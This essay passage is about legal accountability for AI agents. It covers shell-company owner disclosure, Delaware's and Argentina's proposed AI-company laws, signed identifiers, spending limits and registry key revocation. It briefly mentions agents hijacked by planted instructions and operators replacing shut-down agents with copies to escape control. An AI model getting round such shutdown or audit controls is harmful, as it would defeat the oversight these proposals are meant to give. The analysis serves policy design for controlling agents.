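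### Shell companies and owners who escape liability

Registering a company instead of an agent lets people hide behind the company. The founders of a Delaware limited liability company have to give an office address and the name of someone who will accept legal papers, but they don't have to name the owners. An A-corp would have to disclose its human owners, but this closes the gap only if somebody checks that the people named are the real owners. A fraudster could pay a student to be named as the owner, much as a gun trafficker pays a straw purchaser to buy guns.

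Delaware is considering its own version. A June draft, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would let approved applicants form "artificial intelligence companies" in a 30-month trial programme. The owner has to be a Delaware company or other legal entity, so any human is at least one step further away than in an A-corp. The application has to name a contact person and disclose key staff's criminal convictions, but the list of required information doesn't expressly include the names of the applicant's owners.

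Other parts of the draft are stricter. Applicants must prove that they and the new company have enough capital, must agree to be sued in Delaware, and must be able to shut the agent down. They must also open relevant records to audit, and the draft defines records to include everything an agent receives as input or creates as output. If an attacker hijacked the agent with planted instructions, those records could show it.

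Jenkins (2026) asks why anyone would want to protect the owners of Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. He also notes that another business law commentator, Ann Lipton, doubts the new entity would protect owners as intended. Under the draft, applicants aren't immune from civil damages, but since each applicant is itself a company or similar entity, the people behind it may still risk only what they invested. According to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*, the official who would run the programme wrote the proposal with the founder of the firm building it, so someone independent should judge the results.

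Argentina's bill looks tougher on owners. It requires a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability (Stanciuc, 2026, *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*). Experts consulted by the news agency EFE still warned of a "laboratory of artificial impunity" (ABC Color, 2026, *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"*). Even with unlimited liability, a promoter can pay only what they own, and a company could pay someone with no savings to take the role.

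Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability for A-corps, partly because it would encourage people to use them. If an A-corp with $1,000 causes a loss of $50,000, the victim may get only $1,000 and have to bring another claim for the rest. Courts can make owners pay personally if they gave the company too little capital, mixed its money with their own or used it for fraud, but the victim has to prove this, which may cost more than the claim is worth.

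Scholars still disagree about whether the law needs to penalise AIs at all. Hadfield and colleagues point out that existing liability, property and company law might provide enough accountability without giving AIs rights. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib reply that making owners pay for harm they couldn't practically have prevented doesn't deter anyone. But such liability can affect how much people use agents. An owner who would have to pay for any harm seventeen copies cause might start only three, or buy insurance.

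Holding a human owner accountable doesn't work if the owner is bankrupt or out of reach, so it helps if a company has assets to seize. An ordinary company with disclosed owners could hold those assets and use the same keys and tokens. Governments could therefore get most of the benefits of thin identity now, without deciding whether an AI should run a company.

### Where agents are easier to control

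People can fire a gun without anyone's permission, and a car is already on the road when a camera reads its plate. An agent that wants to buy something has to send a request, and the shop can refuse until it sees an identifier. The poor record of gun traces is therefore a weaker argument against agent identifiers than it first seems, because a trace matters most when nobody could check beforehand. The lesson from cars becomes more important, since people register them mainly to use the road. Checking identifiers before accepting requests doesn't help against agents that break into computers, or protect people who never deal with the agent, such as the victim of a deepfake.

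Arbel and colleagues expect checking a signature to take 100 to 300 milliseconds, whereas a gun trace takes days. But the check confirms only the key, and getting the name behind it could still take weeks if that needs a court order.

A register could also show what an agent is allowed to do, such as spend up to $10,000 in one market until a certain date. A payment outside those limits would fail, so this part of the register would work more like an engine immobiliser than a number plate.

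If a registry cancels an A-corp's key, all seventeen copies lose access at the next shop or bank that checks it, wherever they are running. Nobody can disable a stolen pistol remotely in this way. The programs may still keep running, and money they have already sent may be gone.

A mistaken cancellation would take effect just as quickly. Someone who relies on an agent because of a disability could lose access to their bank and pharmacy in the same minute, so they would need a fast appeal and another way to use those services. Banks are a better guide here than gun or car registers, because they freeze cards remotely every day and have to deal with the mistakes.

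### Where agents are harder to control

Customs officers can stop a gun or a car at a border, but a request from an agent abroad can reach a shop just as a local one does. Countries admit each other's cars on their home plates under international treaties. Arbel and colleagues suggest that countries could similarly recognise each other's A-corps if they met minimum standards.

If one country registered anyone who paid, fraudsters everywhere could get valid identifiers there, much as they got paper tags in Texas. Shops would need to see which registry issued an identifier and be free to reject identifiers from careless registries.

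Agents are also easier to replace than guns. The owner of a seized gun has to find and pay for another, but an operator can immediately replace a deleted agent with an identical copy. Ramil and colleagues assume that attackers can copy models at negligible cost and register valid identifiers, so they could run many agents with genuine identifiers. The physical devices that Drake's IETF draft requires at its top levels wouldn't by themselves limit how many copies can act under one identity. Shutting down individual agents would therefore achieve much less than seizing guns does. The lesson from gun dealers applies better, because an agent platform with real customers takes much longer to replace than an agent.

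Even a perfect trace may identify someone in a country that won't help. British councils have the same trouble collecting parking fines from foreign drivers. A victim needs something they can claim against locally, such as a bond or a company that has agreed to be sued there. Some legal scholars worry that AI-run companies would register wherever the rules are weakest. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib answer that governments could control access to American customers and computing power. That wouldn't stop an operator who runs open-weight models on their own machines abroad and steals from shops that don't check. Those shops would be better protected if they demanded a bond before shipping goods.
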